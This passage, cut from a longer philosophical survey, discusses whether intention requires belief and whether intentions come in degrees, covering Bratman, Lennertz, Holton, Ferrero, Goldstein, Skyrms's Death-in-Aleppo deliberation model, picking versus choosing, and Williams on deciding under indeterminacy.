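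The player doubts his aim, so he does not believe that intending to hit target 2 would stop him from hitting target 1. If target 2 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, that intention would sabotage his attempt on target 1, and the rule would forbid him to intend both. Núñez does not claim that this rule should replace the stronger one. The rule covers only conflicts between intentions, so anyone who relied on it would need a separate rule to explain why Bratman would be irrational to intend to stop at the bookstore while believing that he would not.

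The linked games also raise a problem for Bratman's justification for strong consistency, which appeals to the long-run benefits of consistent planning. A good habit can have bad results on a particular occasion. If its general benefits do not count in favour of following it on that occasion, it may be rational to keep a habit that sometimes makes one act irrationally. If they do count, intending to do something seems to give a person a reason to do it, and she could make a foolish decision sensible just by making it. Bratman later added that consistency is part of governing oneself, which is valuable apart from its results, but philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem.

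The disagreement over the player is partly about which role of intention matters most. If guiding a person's efforts is enough to make a state an intention, the player intends to hit each target. If the state must also constrain the rest of his plans, as Bratman holds, he intends to hit neither. On either view, the answer does not depend on his doubt about succeeding.

### "I will probably go to the store"

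In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) gives a more ordinary case of intention with doubt. On a free Sunday, a woman's roommate tells her that they are out of eggs, and she says, "I will go to the store today." She seems to express both a belief and an intention. The following Friday they are out of eggs again, but she is busier, so she says, "I will probably go to the store today." Lennertz argues that this sentence poses a problem for at least one of two natural principles: that intending to do something implies believing one will do it, and that it implies being committed to doing it.

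The Friday sentence directly expresses high confidence. It could be a mere prediction, as if she often walked to the store in her sleep. But if she then lent her car to a neighbour for the whole day, knowing that she couldn't get to the store without it, her roommate could fairly object, just as he could have on Sunday. This suggests that she already has something like an intention to go, and doesn't merely expect to form one later. She also doesn't seem to be expressing a conditional intention, such as to go if the store is open until nine. Her roommate understands her without knowing of any condition, and she may not have one in mind.

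Someone who says that she will "probably" go might have an ordinary intention to go. If so, intending does not imply believing, because adding "probably" implies that she does not believe she will go. If she did believe it, she would normally just say that she will go. Alternatively, she might have only a partial intention, in which case intending does not imply being committed, since she is free to reconsider or stay at home without breaking any norm.

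Lennertz does not choose between these readings. The roommate has less to complain about if she fails to go on Friday than on Sunday, perhaps because she was less committed on Friday, or perhaps because she expressed less confidence and so gave him less reason to rely on her. However, if she had said there was a 75 percent chance she would go, it is not obvious that she would have expressed three-quarters of an intention.

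A defender of the belief condition could say that she does believe she will go and is being cautious, since Lennertz grants that high confidence is compatible with belief. However, she can naturally add "but I might not" to the Friday sentence, whereas "I will go to the store today, but I might not" sounds wrong. Lennertz uses this contrast against David Velleman, who argues that if people could intend without believing, "I will go, but I don't believe that I will" should sound fine. Lennertz replies that it sounds wrong because "I will go" itself expresses the belief. People who intend to go but have doubts can say "I will probably go", as Grice's concert-goer could have done to avoid confusing his friend.

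Bratman can readily accept that the woman has an ordinary intention without the belief, as he does in the bookstore case. He could not so easily accept an intention without commitment, because on his theory commitment distinguishes intentions from desires. Pears and Setiya can also say that she has an ordinary intention, since they require only some confidence, and she has plenty.

Cognitivists who require full belief have to say that her intention is partial. Marušić and Schwenkler say this about people who doubt that they will follow through. They describe partial intentions as either conditional or weak, where a weak intention is one that the person expects she may give up if she meets difficulty or temptation. Lennertz answers that nearly every intention is weak in this sense, since he would reconsider almost any of his own for a billion dollars. If a partial intention is just an intention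 with less than full belief, then saying that she partially intends differs only in name from saying that she is committed but has doubts. To make the difference more than verbal, cognitivists need partial intentions that leave a person less than committed, and then they have to explain why such a state is an intention.

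## Whether intentions come in degrees

A person can be more or less confident that it will rain, and can want a holiday more or less strongly, but it is less clear whether she can intend something to a greater or lesser degree. Colin McGinn is undecided in *Degrees of Intention*. He observes that nobody seems to make up her mind only to some extent, and asks "what would a feeble lukewarm intention even feel like?" But he also suggests that ordinary language may mislead people into thinking that intention has no degrees.

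Marušić and Schwenkler's view requires partial intentions, but philosophers who have tried to define them use the term in at least two senses. Richard Holton calls an intention partial when the agent keeps an alternative plan alongside it. Simon Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, calls an intention partial when it is weak, with strength measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Two plans for one end

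Holton introduced his notion of partial intention in a 2008 paper, "Partial Belief, Partial Intention". One of its examples, which Avery Archer quotes in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, concerns a man with overdue library books. The library will suspend his borrowing unless he returns or renews them by the end of the day. His best option is to drop them off on his way home from a seminar, but he knows he will probably ride straight past once he is on his bike, thinking about the discussion. He could renew them online instead, but his password is on a scrap of paper at home, and he would need the laptop he usually leaves at work. He sets off for the seminar carrying both the books and the laptop.

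The man seems reasonable in having both plans, although he cannot carry out both. But he would be unreasonable to leave the books or the laptop behind while he kept both plans. Archer explains why it is hard to account for both facts. If the man fully intends to return the books and fully intends to renew them, he has to bring both the books and the laptop, but he intends two things that he knows exclude each other. If he has a single intention, to return the books or renew them, he is consistent, but he does not strictly need either one, since he could carry out the intention with the other.

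Perhaps he intends to return the books, and to renew them if he does not return them. Archer rejects this reading too, because "renew them if he does not return them" is logically equivalent to "return them or renew them", which his intention to return them already covers. This argument is inadequate because intending to return the books does not ensure that he will, and the man thinks he may forget. If he intends to renew them in that case and needs the laptop to do so, he has an ordinary reason to pack it.

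The conditional reading works less well when the agent has no particular conditions in mind. In *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (2016), Luca Ferrero discusses an example from Holton's 2009 book in which a man wants to remove a tree that a storm brought down. He could lever it with a crowbar, cut it up with a chainsaw, drag it away with a rope or phone a tree company. He doesn't yet know which is best or what would decide the matter, and he prepares for all of them.

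Holton's solution is that the agent has a partial intention to carry out each plan. He calls an intention partial if the agent has it in order to achieve some end and also has at least one alternative intention for achieving the same end. He models this on belief. Someone who partially believes that a friend will come treats both her coming and her staying away as live possibilities, whereas full belief that she will come excludes the, second possibility. Treating two incompatible outcomes as live is reasonable, and Holton thinks that partially intending two incompatible actions can be equally reasonable. The agent must still take the necessary means to each, and must not fully believe that he will fail. In the paper's abstract, which appears in his online *Bibliography*, Holton concludes that the main links between intention and belief are norms about which combinations are reasonable, and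 that belief is not part of what intention is.

Partial intentions in this sense do not vary in strength, because an intention either has an alternative beside it or doesn't. If the man with the library books gives up the idea of renewing them, his intention to return them becomes full, even if he is no surer that he will remember. Doubt alone does not make an intention partial. Bratman might cycle past the bookstore, but he has no second plan for buying the book. The woman who will "probably" go to the store also has no second plan for getting eggs, as far as anyone knows. Holton's definition is therefore little help to cognitivists who want to say that people with doubts have only partial intentions.

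Keeping several plans open also has drawbacks, which Holton (2014), in *Intention as a Model for Belief*, illustrates with two invented families. The Gadgers contact one another all day and decide at the last minute who will collect the children, while the Luddeys agree on a plan in the morning and, barring accidents, stick to it. The Gadgers can arrange to meet at short notice almost anywhere in the city, but they can't tell anyone in advance when they will be free, and they often lose track of their own arrangements. The Luddeys make firm appointments and seldom move them. Holton does not say which family lives better, but he thinks that people, with their limited memory and attention, need some fixed points to plan around, and that the simple, full intention is therefore the basic kind. He also doubts that people have the kind of degrees of belief that probability theorists describe.

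### Whether ordinary intentions are enough

Archer objects that Holton describes a situation that partial intentions might explain but doesn't say what partial intentions are. A woman may be less than sure that she will get a promotion this year without ever having considered the thought that she won't. If her confidence is 0.45, arithmetic leaves 0.55 for the alternative, but she need not have a second attitude. So competing attitudes are not what make a belief partial, and Archer sees no reason why they should make an intention partial. A theory of partial intention should explain how someone can reasonably have two competing plans, but Holton defines partial intention as having them.

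Holton could answer that an agent's other plans affect which norms apply to an intention, much as a bet that would be reckless on its own can be sensible alongside an opposite bet. But then "partial" describes how the intention fits into the agent's plans, and the intention itself may be ordinary.

On Archer's account, the man fully intends to avoid suspension, to try to return the books, and to try to renew them. He can try to return and renew them even though he cannot do both. Holton had already objected that it would be strange to say the man intends to *try* to return the books when there is no obstacle such as a siege of the library, and that if he gets home with them still in his bag, he will not even have tried. Archer answers that a bad memory is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that a person can intend to try to do something without ever trying. For example, someone who has a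 stroke just before kicking a ball still intended to kick it.

Intending to try must also give the man a reason to pack the books. To meet this requirement, Archer uses a strict sense of trying, on which a person tries to do something only if she does everything in her power that she believes it requires. For example, Emma brings $500 to an auction and bids for a vase until the price passes $350. She then stops trying to buy it, although she has money left. In this sense, the man cannot try to return the books without bringing them.

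Archer counts packing the laptop as trying to renew the books. But if the man remembers to stop at the library and returns them on the way home, he will never open his laptop, and he doesn't plan to in that case. It seems wrong to say that he tried to renew the books online that day; he was only ready to. He intended to try to renew them if he had not returned them, which is again a conditional intention.

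Ferrero also uses only full intentions, but gives them more complicated contents. He imagines having decided to go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time. He isn't indifferent between them, as he might be between two cookies on a tray. He expects to find out later which is better, and until then he is willing to pay for separate preparations to keep both possible. Ferrero calls this a *pro-tempore disjunctive intention*, an intention to do one thing or the other while keeping both open for now. He intends to pursue both trips until he judges one better or can no longer pursue both, and then to pursue only one.

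This intention satisfies agglomeration because Ferrero can carry out everything he intends, which does not include being in Italy and Austria at once. When he drops Austria, he is carrying out his plan rather than abandoning it, so the intention can be as stable as any other. It also helps other people plan. A friend who knows that he will be in Italy or Austria knows more about where to find him than one who knows only that he has firmly decided to go "to Europe".

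Holton argued that a disjunctive intention could not explain why the man with the fallen tree phones the tree company, whereas a partial intention to use the company could. Ferrero replies that the man phones because he intends to keep that method available and believes he must phone to do so. This can also explain why he phones now, which may be because he will be busy later preparing to use one of the other methods. A partial intention that concerns only the company leaves out this reason. Ferrero also thinks philosophers should not introduce a new kind of attitude if a familiar one with a richer content will do.

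His definition needs a small change to fit the library books. As written, it implies that the man should stop preparing to renew them, since he already thinks it better to return them, but he keeps preparing because he may forget to return them. He could still fully intend to keep both plans going until one succeeds, which is in the spirit of Ferrero's proposal.

### Twenty cathedrals

Goldstein argues for degrees of intention with an example that does not involve competing plans for the same end. Susan is planning a trip to Europe and wants to visit 20 cathedrals, each of which charges admission. She works out how to get to each one and when to go, then finds that she can afford only 19 tickets. But she is quite sure that at least one visit will fall through, since cathedrals sometimes close for special events and transit workers sometimes strike, so she keeps her plans for all 20.

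Susan seems reasonable, but Goldstein argues that she cannot satisfy two norms together. One is agglomeration, which tells her to combine the things she intends. The other, which he calls Noncontradiction, forbids her to intend to do something and also intend not to do it. The conflict arises as follows:

1. Susan intends to visit each of the 20 cathedrals.
2. By repeated use of agglomeration, she ought to intend to visit all 20.
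3. She also intends to skip at least one, because she knows that she cannot pay for them all.
4. If she obeyed agglomeration, she would intend to visit all 20 and intend not to, which Noncontradiction forbids.

Goldstein keeps Noncontradiction and rejects agglomeration, using the preface paradox as his model. In that paradox, a historian believes every claim in her carefully researched book but admits in the preface that at least one of them is probably false. Many philosophers conclude that a person can reasonably believe each of many claims without believing that all of them are true.

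The combined action is impossible in Susan's case, but merely bad in another of Goldstein's cases. Sam makes 100 New Year's resolutions after careful thought, and each seems right to her. An omniscient demon then tells her that at least one would turn out so badly that carrying out all 100 would be worse than not doing so. The demon will not say which, but it offers to thwart one of the actions, and she accepts. She has good reason to intend each action and good reason to intend that she not perform them all.

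If Goldstein is right, Bratman loses his argument against the view that intending something requires thinking one is more likely than not to do it. Bratman could reply that Susan intends only to *try* to visit each cathedral, just as the player of the linked video games intends only to try to hit each target. Goldstein finds this plausible for two targets but much less so for 20 cathedrals. By that reasoning, if Susan learned that she could not carry out everything she intended in her whole life, it would follow that she intended none of those things, only to try to do them.

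Ferrero's approach suggests another reply. Perhaps Susan intends to visit each cathedral unless she has already visited the other 19. She can carry out that plan whatever closes, and its intentions are consistent when combined. She might well describe this plan if someone asked what she would do with every cathedral open. But she may never have considered that question, because she is so sure that something will close, and her plan for the last cathedral may be just like her plan for the first.

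Sam Shpall (2016), in *The Calendar Paradox*, independently published a similar puzzle. As Goldstein reports it, Shpall's agent intends each of a series of actions while believing that she cannot perform them all. The case challenges the combination of two claims: that it is irrational to intend something one believes one will not do, and that anyone who may rationally intend each of two actions may rationally intend both together. Shpall considers giving up the first claim. That would not help Susan. Unlike Shpall's agent, she intends to skip a cathedral, so she would still violate Noncontradiction if she also intended to visit all 20. Shpall also suggests that the states people call intentions often involve only partial commitment, and come in degrees. Shpall calls such states inclinations, but does not argue, as Goldstein does, that their degrees should obey the laws of probability.

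### Measuring an intention

Goldstein builds his scale from dispositions. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of the relevant cases, such as falls from various heights. Bratman described intentions partly in terms of how they dispose people to act and reason, and Goldstein picks out three of these dispositions: to do the thing intended, to look for means to it, and not to reconsider it. He measures each by the share of cases in which the person behaves in that way, and then takes a weighted sum:

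degree of intention = w₁ × (acts) + w₂ × (seeks means) + w₃ × (does not reconsider)

The weights add up to 1. Goldstein does not fix them and thinks they are probably vague and vary with context. A person fully intends an action if her degree of intention is high enough. He also offers a formula for the threshold, W/(W + R), where R is how good it is to intend something that belongs to one's goal and W is how bad it is to intend something that goes against it. If W is four times R, she fully intends an action when her degree of intention is above 0.8.

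He argues that a rational person's degrees of intention follow the rules of probability. No degree is below 0, anything logically guaranteed has degree 1, and if two actions exclude each other, the degree for doing one or the other is the sum of their separate degrees. Suppose Susan always misses exactly one of the 20 cathedrals, she is equally likely to miss any of them, and all three of her dispositions follow this pattern. She visits each cathedral in 19 cases out of 20, so she intends each visit to degree 0.95. She never visits all 20, so she intends that to degree 0, and she intends to skip at least one to degree 1.

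If the degree must be above 0.8 for full intention, Susan fully intends each visit and also intends to skip one. She intends any two visits together to degree 0.90, any three to 0.85 and any four to 0.80. She therefore fully intends any three together but not any four, so agglomeration fails at four visits. If there had been two cathedrals and money for one, she could have intended each only to degree 0.5, and would have fully intended neither. This fits Bratman's verdict on the player of the linked games, who can hit at most one of two targets.

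Goldstein also gives a rule for updating these degrees as plans become firmer. When a person becomes completely set on one action, her degree of intention for every other action should become her previous degree for it conditional on that one. If Susan commits completely to the first cathedral, the one she misses must be among the other 19, so her degree for each of those falls from 0.95 to 18/19, or about 0.947. If she commits completely to 19, her degree for the last falls to 0.

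Susan's dispositions probably don't have this pattern. She has worked out a route and a date for all 20 cathedrals, so she seems to look for a means to each visit in every case, rather than in 95 percent of cases. That would give her a score of 1 for each visit on this disposition. But if 20 things each have probability 1, the probability that all 20 happen is also 1, and Susan is certainly not looking for a way to visit all 20.

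Goldstein can reply that planning a route is not enough to count as looking for means, because in the sense he suggests, a person looks for means to an action only if she intends something that she believes will be sufficient for it. However, his argument also assumes that any means to "A or B" is a means to A or a means to B, and Susan's budget is a counterexample. Taking money for only 19 tickets guarantees that she will miss at least one cathedral, but it is not a means to missing any particular one.

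Goldstein accepts that his argument depends on which dispositions make up an intention, so he gives another argument that does not. It adapts Jim Joyce's work on degrees of belief. Goldstein proposes that intention aims at the good as belief aims at the truth. Given some view of which possible world is best, the ideal degrees of intention are 1 for everything the person does in that world and 0 for everything else. He measures how far her actual degrees are from the ideal ones by squaring the differences and adding them up.

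Suppose a woman intends to go to the gym to degree 0.8 and intends not to go to degree 0.6. These degrees break the rules of probability because they add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Her shortfall is the sum of the squared differences between her degrees and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the best option and 0 for the other. If it is best to go, her shortfall is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, and if it is best not to go, it is 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. With degrees of 0.6 and 0.4, the shortfalls would be 0.32 and 0.72, so she would do better whichever option is best. Bruno de Finetti proved that any set of degrees that breaks the rules of probability has an alternative that obeys them and has a smaller shortfall whichever option is best, while a set that already obeys them has no such alternative.

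The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over whether intentions should match the best world. Goldstein argues that they should, using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She need not drink it. The intention would have excellent results, yet it seems irrational. Goldstein's explanation is that she does not drink the toxin in the best world, so the intention does not match that world. But in the best world for the man with the library books, he returns them and leaves his laptop at work. He plans for more than that because he knows he may forget. Matching the best world seems a poor standard for a plan meant to guard against failure.

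### Acting in 60 percent of cases

Ferrero's choice between Italy and Austria is partly settled, since he will certainly go to one but has not decided which. Suppose he would go to Italy in 60 percent of cases and to Austria in the rest. Holton's definition does not clearly apply, because the conference and the festival serve different ends. Archer could say that Ferrero intends to try to go to each, but trying to go to Italy, in Archer's strict sense, requires doing everything necessary to get there, and Ferrero has not decided to do that.

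On Goldstein's view, if all three dispositions follow the same shares, Ferrero intends to go to Italy to degree 0.6, to Austria to degree 0.4, and to one or the other to degree 1. If the threshold for full intention is 0.8, he fully intends to go to one of the two places but does not fully intend to go to Italy. Ferrero would agree with both verdicts. But Goldstein would call the 0.6 a weak intention to go to Italy, while Ferrero sees only a full intention to keep Italy available for now.

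The figure of 60 percent cannot settle this by itself, because very different people can share it. Imagine three people who each go to the gym in 60 percent of cases. One has firmly decided to go and packs a bag, but often forgets. Another also packs a bag, but decides afresh each time whether to go. The last makes no preparations and goes if he happens to feel like it when he passes the door. If the three dispositions have equal weights, their scores might be as follows:

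| Person | Acts | Seeks means | Does not reconsider | Degree of intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided but forgetful | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Prepared but undecided | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Goes on impulse | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The forgetful person is fully committed but does not reliably carry out the commitment. The person who goes on impulse has no commitment, but he still scores 0.20 because Goldstein counts acting as part of intending. Goldstein admits a related difficulty, which is that someone may be strongly set on an action so hard that she would succeed in very few cases, making her score for acting too low. He suggests that one might count trying instead of succeeding, though this would complicate his proof. This change would not help the forgetful person, who does not even try in 40 percent of cases.

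The person who packs a bag but stays undecided is the hardest to classify. She is committed to keeping the gym available, as Ferrero is to keeping Italy available, but not to going. A score of 0.53 makes her look about half committed to going, because her high score for preparing offsets her complete readiness to reconsider. On Bratman's theory, preparing should not offset this, because someone completely ready to reconsider whether to go has not settled the question.

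Commitments may still differ in strength, if strength means how much it takes to make a person reconsider. One person might skip the gym because of drizzle, and another only because of a fever. The first has the weaker commitment, but if she lives somewhere dry and the other is often ill, she may go more often.

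## Choices not yet settled, or settled at random

An observer who knows a woman's habits can say that she goes to the gym in 60 percent of cases. It is less clear whether she can say this about herself while she is still deciding. In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, an agent assigns probabilities to things that affect how her options turn out, such as the weather or other people's actions. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also assign probabilities to the options themselves.

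### Probabilities for one's own acts

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. One argument for this view concerns bets, which theorists often use to measure how confident people are. Suppose a friend sells a woman a bet that pays £10 if she goes to the gym tonight. If she doesn't mind going, she would pay £9 as readily as £1, because she can make sure of winning. The price she would pay therefore reflects her control over the outcome and doesn't measure how likely she had thought she was to go.

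Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He held that a person can choose only among options that she thinks she might take. Suppose the woman can work out which option is best by her own standards, and is certain that she will choose rationally. She is then certain that she will not take any of the others, so on Levi's view they are no longer options and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concluded that a person who is still deliberating cannot assume that she will choose rationally, and should not assign probabilities to what she will choose.

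James Joyce replied that bets may be a bad way to measure this kind of belief, just as a thermometer that heats the water gives a false reading even though the water had a temperature. Joyce also thinks that beliefs about one's own present choice are unusual because they help to make themselves true, so a deliberating agent need not base them on her past record. Alan Hájek also rejects the ban in his 2016 paper "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction". It would be oddly selective, since the woman can estimate how likely she is to go next month, and her friend can estimate how likely the woman is to go tonight.

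The ban would also extend to other beliefs. Suppose the woman gives herself a 0.9 chance of aching tomorrow if she goes and a 0.1 chance if she doesn't. If she puts her overall chance of aching at 0.58, she is committed to a 0.6 chance of going, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. To avoid having a probability for going, she would have to avoid having one for aching and for anything else that depends on whether she goes.

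None of this answers Levi's argument about options. One reply is that nobody is completely certain of choosing rationally, so every option keeps some small probability. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) supports a bolder reply, that people can decide to do what they are already certain they will do. She is arguing against the Kantian idea that predicting and deciding belong to separate points of view, but her examples also count against Levi.

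In one example, a person is wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is confident that she will, and she believes her friend. She still has to decide, because she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she does not need to forget the prediction and, if anything, has more reason to trust it.

Hieronymi thinks philosophers have confused being certain of something with being unable to affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide about it. The adoption is certain, yet it depends on the agent's decision. If an option has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the agent, Levi cannot infer that an act is no longer an option once she is certain she won't do it. He could reply that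 nobody in the adoption case is really certain, but then the agent assigns a high probability to her own act, which he said she could not do.

Predicting one's own choices can be harmful. Professor Procrastinate is asked to write a review, thinks he ought to do it, and predicts that he won't. On Hieronymi's view, his problem is that he expects to decide badly, not that he lets a prediction affect his decision. A whistle-blower, for example, can reasonably count on her own resolve when she decides to speak out. Procrastinate could raise the stakes with a side bet or decline the invitation.

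### Death in Aleppo

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a case in which expecting to do something makes it a worse thing to do, unlike in these examples. In a version of it, a woman must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death has already predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there, and Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. If she goes to the other city, she lives.

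She wants to go to whichever city Death is not in, and one of the two journeys would take her there, but she cannot choose it under that description. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains why with the example of a walker who finds berries that might be blueberries or might be poisonous. Decision theorists rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If "eat a blueberry" were one of the walker's options, the calculation would leave out the poison, and eating would look best even to someone who was almost sure the berries were poisonous. An option therefore must not include information the agent lacks. It must also be specific enough to separate her possible acts. "Eat something" is too vague if the walker also has a cracker in her bag, because it covers eating either the cracker or the berries.

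Strictly, even "go to Aleppo" may include too much, since her coach could break down. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, argues that only acts of trying or willing fully meet the standard for options, although people sensibly ignore remote possibilities in ordinary talk. He also notes that people judge an option by its effects, not its causes. Jack would hire a £2,000 limousine only if he were very rich, but that is no reason for him to hire one, because hiring one would not make him rich. Causal decision theory evaluates options in this way, so under it the woman treats Death's location as something she cannot change, while using what she knows about her own leanings to estimate where Death is.

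Brian Skyrms modelled this kind of deliberation in a book published in 1990. He represents a half-made choice as a set of probabilities for the options. These are the agent's current inclinations, and they shift as she thinks about them. Let p be the woman's inclination to go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is there is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.66, so her chance of surviving is 0.34 in Aleppo and 0.66 in Damascus. Her inclination to go to Aleppo therefore falls. As it falls, Death is less likely to have predicted Aleppo, and Damascus loses some of its advantage.

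Skyrms considered several rules for how far an inclination should move at each step, including one adapted from the work of the game theorist John Nash. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the woman first calculates the value of acting on her present inclinations, which is 0.7 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.436. Damascus beats this by 0.224, and Aleppo does not beat it at all. She adds 0.224 to her inclination to Damascus and rescales both so that they add up to 1. Her inclination to Aleppo is now 0.7/1.224, or about 0.57. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures:

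| Inclination to Aleppo | Chance of survival in Aleppo | Chance of survival in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The inclination approaches 0.5, where the two cities are equally good and nothing moves it further. If she had started at 0.3, it would have risen to the same point.

The resting point does not measure how much she favours a city. Suppose she has always wanted to see Aleppo, so going there is worth 0.2 more to her, whether or not she survives. Her inclination towards Aleppo then comes to rest at 0.625, where each city has a value of 0.6. She is still indifferent between them, although she leans towards Aleppo.

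### What she intends at the resting point

At 0.5 the woman is set on going to one of the two cities. On Bratman's planning theory she does not intend to go to Aleppo, because she has not settled whether to go there. Cognitivists who require full belief agree, since she does not believe she will go there. On Goldstein's scale she might have an intention of degree 0.5 for each city, but only if her preparations and her readiness to reconsider followed her inclination.

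Unlike Ferrero, who was keeping Italy and Austria open until he found out which was better, she has nothing more to find out. More thought won't help her decide either, so to settle the matter she has to pick a city without a reason for preferring it.

Suppose she settles on Aleppo and believes that she will go. Her inclination to Aleppo is now 1, which makes her chance of survival 0.1 there and 0.9 in Damascus. If she thinks about this, she will want to change her mind, and the same thing will happen if she settles on Damascus. She therefore cannot keep an intention to go to either city if she reflects on it in this way, though she can remain undecided.

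Bratman's view suggests how she might still intend to go to Aleppo. Like the woman on her way to the theatre, she may do better not to think again. She can foresee that if she reopens the question, she will only end up at 0.5 again, so she has some reason to buy her ticket and stop thinking about it. She can keep her intention by not reconsidering it, even while knowing that it would not survive if she did.

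An inclination of 0.5 also differs from a decision to toss a coin. If Death cannot predict coin tosses, a traveller who tosses a coin and obeys it will survive half the time, whereas those who make up their own minds survive one time in ten. *Why Be Random?* endorses randomising in such a case for a reason it calls "banal but unassailable": if the best-looking option involves randomising, the agent should take it. It also argues that a random device helps any agent with a limited memory, even one who can work out the best course of action without effort.

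### Picking

In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is selecting an option for a reason, from picking, which is selecting one without a reason to prefer it to the others. A shopper who wants a tin of soup and faces a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take one but no reason to take any particular one. She is in the same position as Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starves between two equal piles of hay, but she picks a tin anyway.

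People can also reasonably pick when the options are not identical. Someone facing two closed doors may know that one leads to something much better, but not which one. A traveller could find reasons to prefer one hotel to another, but may just take one without looking for them. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested that people may pick rather than choose in some of the most important decisions of their lives.

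Once the shopper is reaching for the tin on the left, she intends to take that tin, even though she has no reason to prefer it. She guides her hand towards it and could say what she is doing if asked. She is taking a tin because she wants soup, but if someone asks why she took that one, she can answer "no reason". If another customer gets there first, she will readily give up her intention and take the next tin without regret.

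Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to randomise. Suppose someone can have either of two equally good cupcakes. If she chooses one at random, she chooses that cupcake, and "at random" describes how she chose it, as "quickly" might, whereas if she decides to toss a coin, she chooses the toss. The coin does not remove the need to pick, because tossing it is worth exactly as much to her as taking a cupcake straight away, so she now has three tied options instead of two. If she does toss, she also has to pick which cupcake goes with heads.

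### Intending the toss and intending its result

The woman who was going to phone Ann or Ben has chosen to randomise. Before the toss, she intends to phone Ann if the coin lands heads and Ben if it lands tails. She can intend this without intending to phone Ann, and the difference shows in what would count as a mistake. If the coin lands heads but the machine misreads it and rings Ben, her plan has gone wrong, even though she would have been equally happy if the coin had landed tails and she had phoned Ben. If the machine works properly, her plan succeeds whether it rings Ann after heads or Ben after tails.

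If the machine dials at once, she does not seem to phone Ann intentionally, whether or not intending requires belief, because she does nothing to make the coin land heads. The player of Bratman's linked video games, by contrast, hit target 1 intentionally, despite his doubts, because he steered towards it with skill.

If she dials the number herself after seeing the result, she can explain her new intention to phone Ann by saying that the coin landed heads, though this is a reason only because of her plan. She can also refuse to follow the result. People sometimes discover, when they see how a coin has landed, that they were hoping for the other side. Someone who intends to follow a procedure normally comes to intend its result, but she still has to form that new intention.

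An agent can still be responsible for a particular result he did not intend. For example, a manager might put ten employees' names in a hat, draw Jones's name, and dismiss him. The manager did not intend to dismiss Jones before the draw, but he cannot call the dismissal an accident, because he intended to dismiss whoever's name he drew.

### When there is no fact about which option is better

The shopper's tins are equally good, and the traveller to Aleppo is missing a fact about where Death is. In other cases there may be no fact to find. Williams borrows an imaginary machine, the Cabinet, from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in and someone called Omega comes out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is still Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers him an investment that will make Omega rich, but will use up the money for Alpha's last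 party. The table gives Williams's values for the two options and adds a third, letting a fair coin decide:

| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |
| Toss a coin | +55 | −95 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average each row. Investing would score 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But if there is no fact about whether he survives, it is not obvious that he should average at all. There are two ways of making the matter precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. Under each, it is clear what he should do, but the two answers conflict.

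Williams starts from a rule called Caprice, which permits any option that at least one sharpening ranks best, so Alpha may either invest or refuse. He then adds a rule of his own, Randomize, under which Alpha should choose each option with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. If half of them favour investing, he should invest half the time. Williams only sketches why Alpha shouldn't always choose the same way. Alpha would be treating Omega as himself if he always invested and as someone else if he always refused, although neither is definitely right.

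However, Alpha should not toss a coin. The coin's values lie halfway between those of the other two options in each column, so it is not the best option on either sharpening. With the cupcakes, the person did equally well whether they chose at random or chose to randomise. Here the theory recommends choosing at random but forbids choosing to randomise.

Random choices can also combine to leave an agent worse off. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract for half his money back. If he accepts, he gets half a party and no riches, which leaves him 5 worse off than if he had never invested, whether or not he is Omega. If he made each choice by a separate fair coin flip, this would happen a quarter of the time. To prevent it, Williams proposes that by investing, Alpha rules out the sharpenings on which investing was wrong, and must make his later choices by those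 that remain.

Williams describes two ways to understand this remedy. On the first, Alpha stays as uncertain as before but keeps track of what he has done, so that his choices do not clash. He intends to invest without believing that he will benefit, and his earlier choice constrains his later ones much as a plan does in Bratman's theory. On the second, Alpha also makes up his mind about himself when he decides what to do. He judges that he will survive, although he had no better grounds for thinking so than for thinking the opposite.

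Sarah Moss objected to Williams's account in 2015. She holds that rational action depends on a person's present state of mind, so an earlier choice cannot bind someone merely because they made it. On her account, someone torn between several precise views can identify with one of them, as a person in a moral dilemma may side with one of two obligations, and should act on that view. Alpha should therefore reject the broker's second offer if he still identifies with the view that he will survive, but he may accept it if he has changed his mind.

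Moss need not explain why an arbitrary choice should keep binding Alpha, but she has to allow that he may reasonably do something that leaves him certain to be worse off than if he had refused at the start. Williams rules that out, but has to give an arbitrary choice lasting authority. Bratman's reasons for having plans favour Williams, because an agent who can freely reverse such a choice from one step to the next is hard for others, and for herself, to coordinate with.

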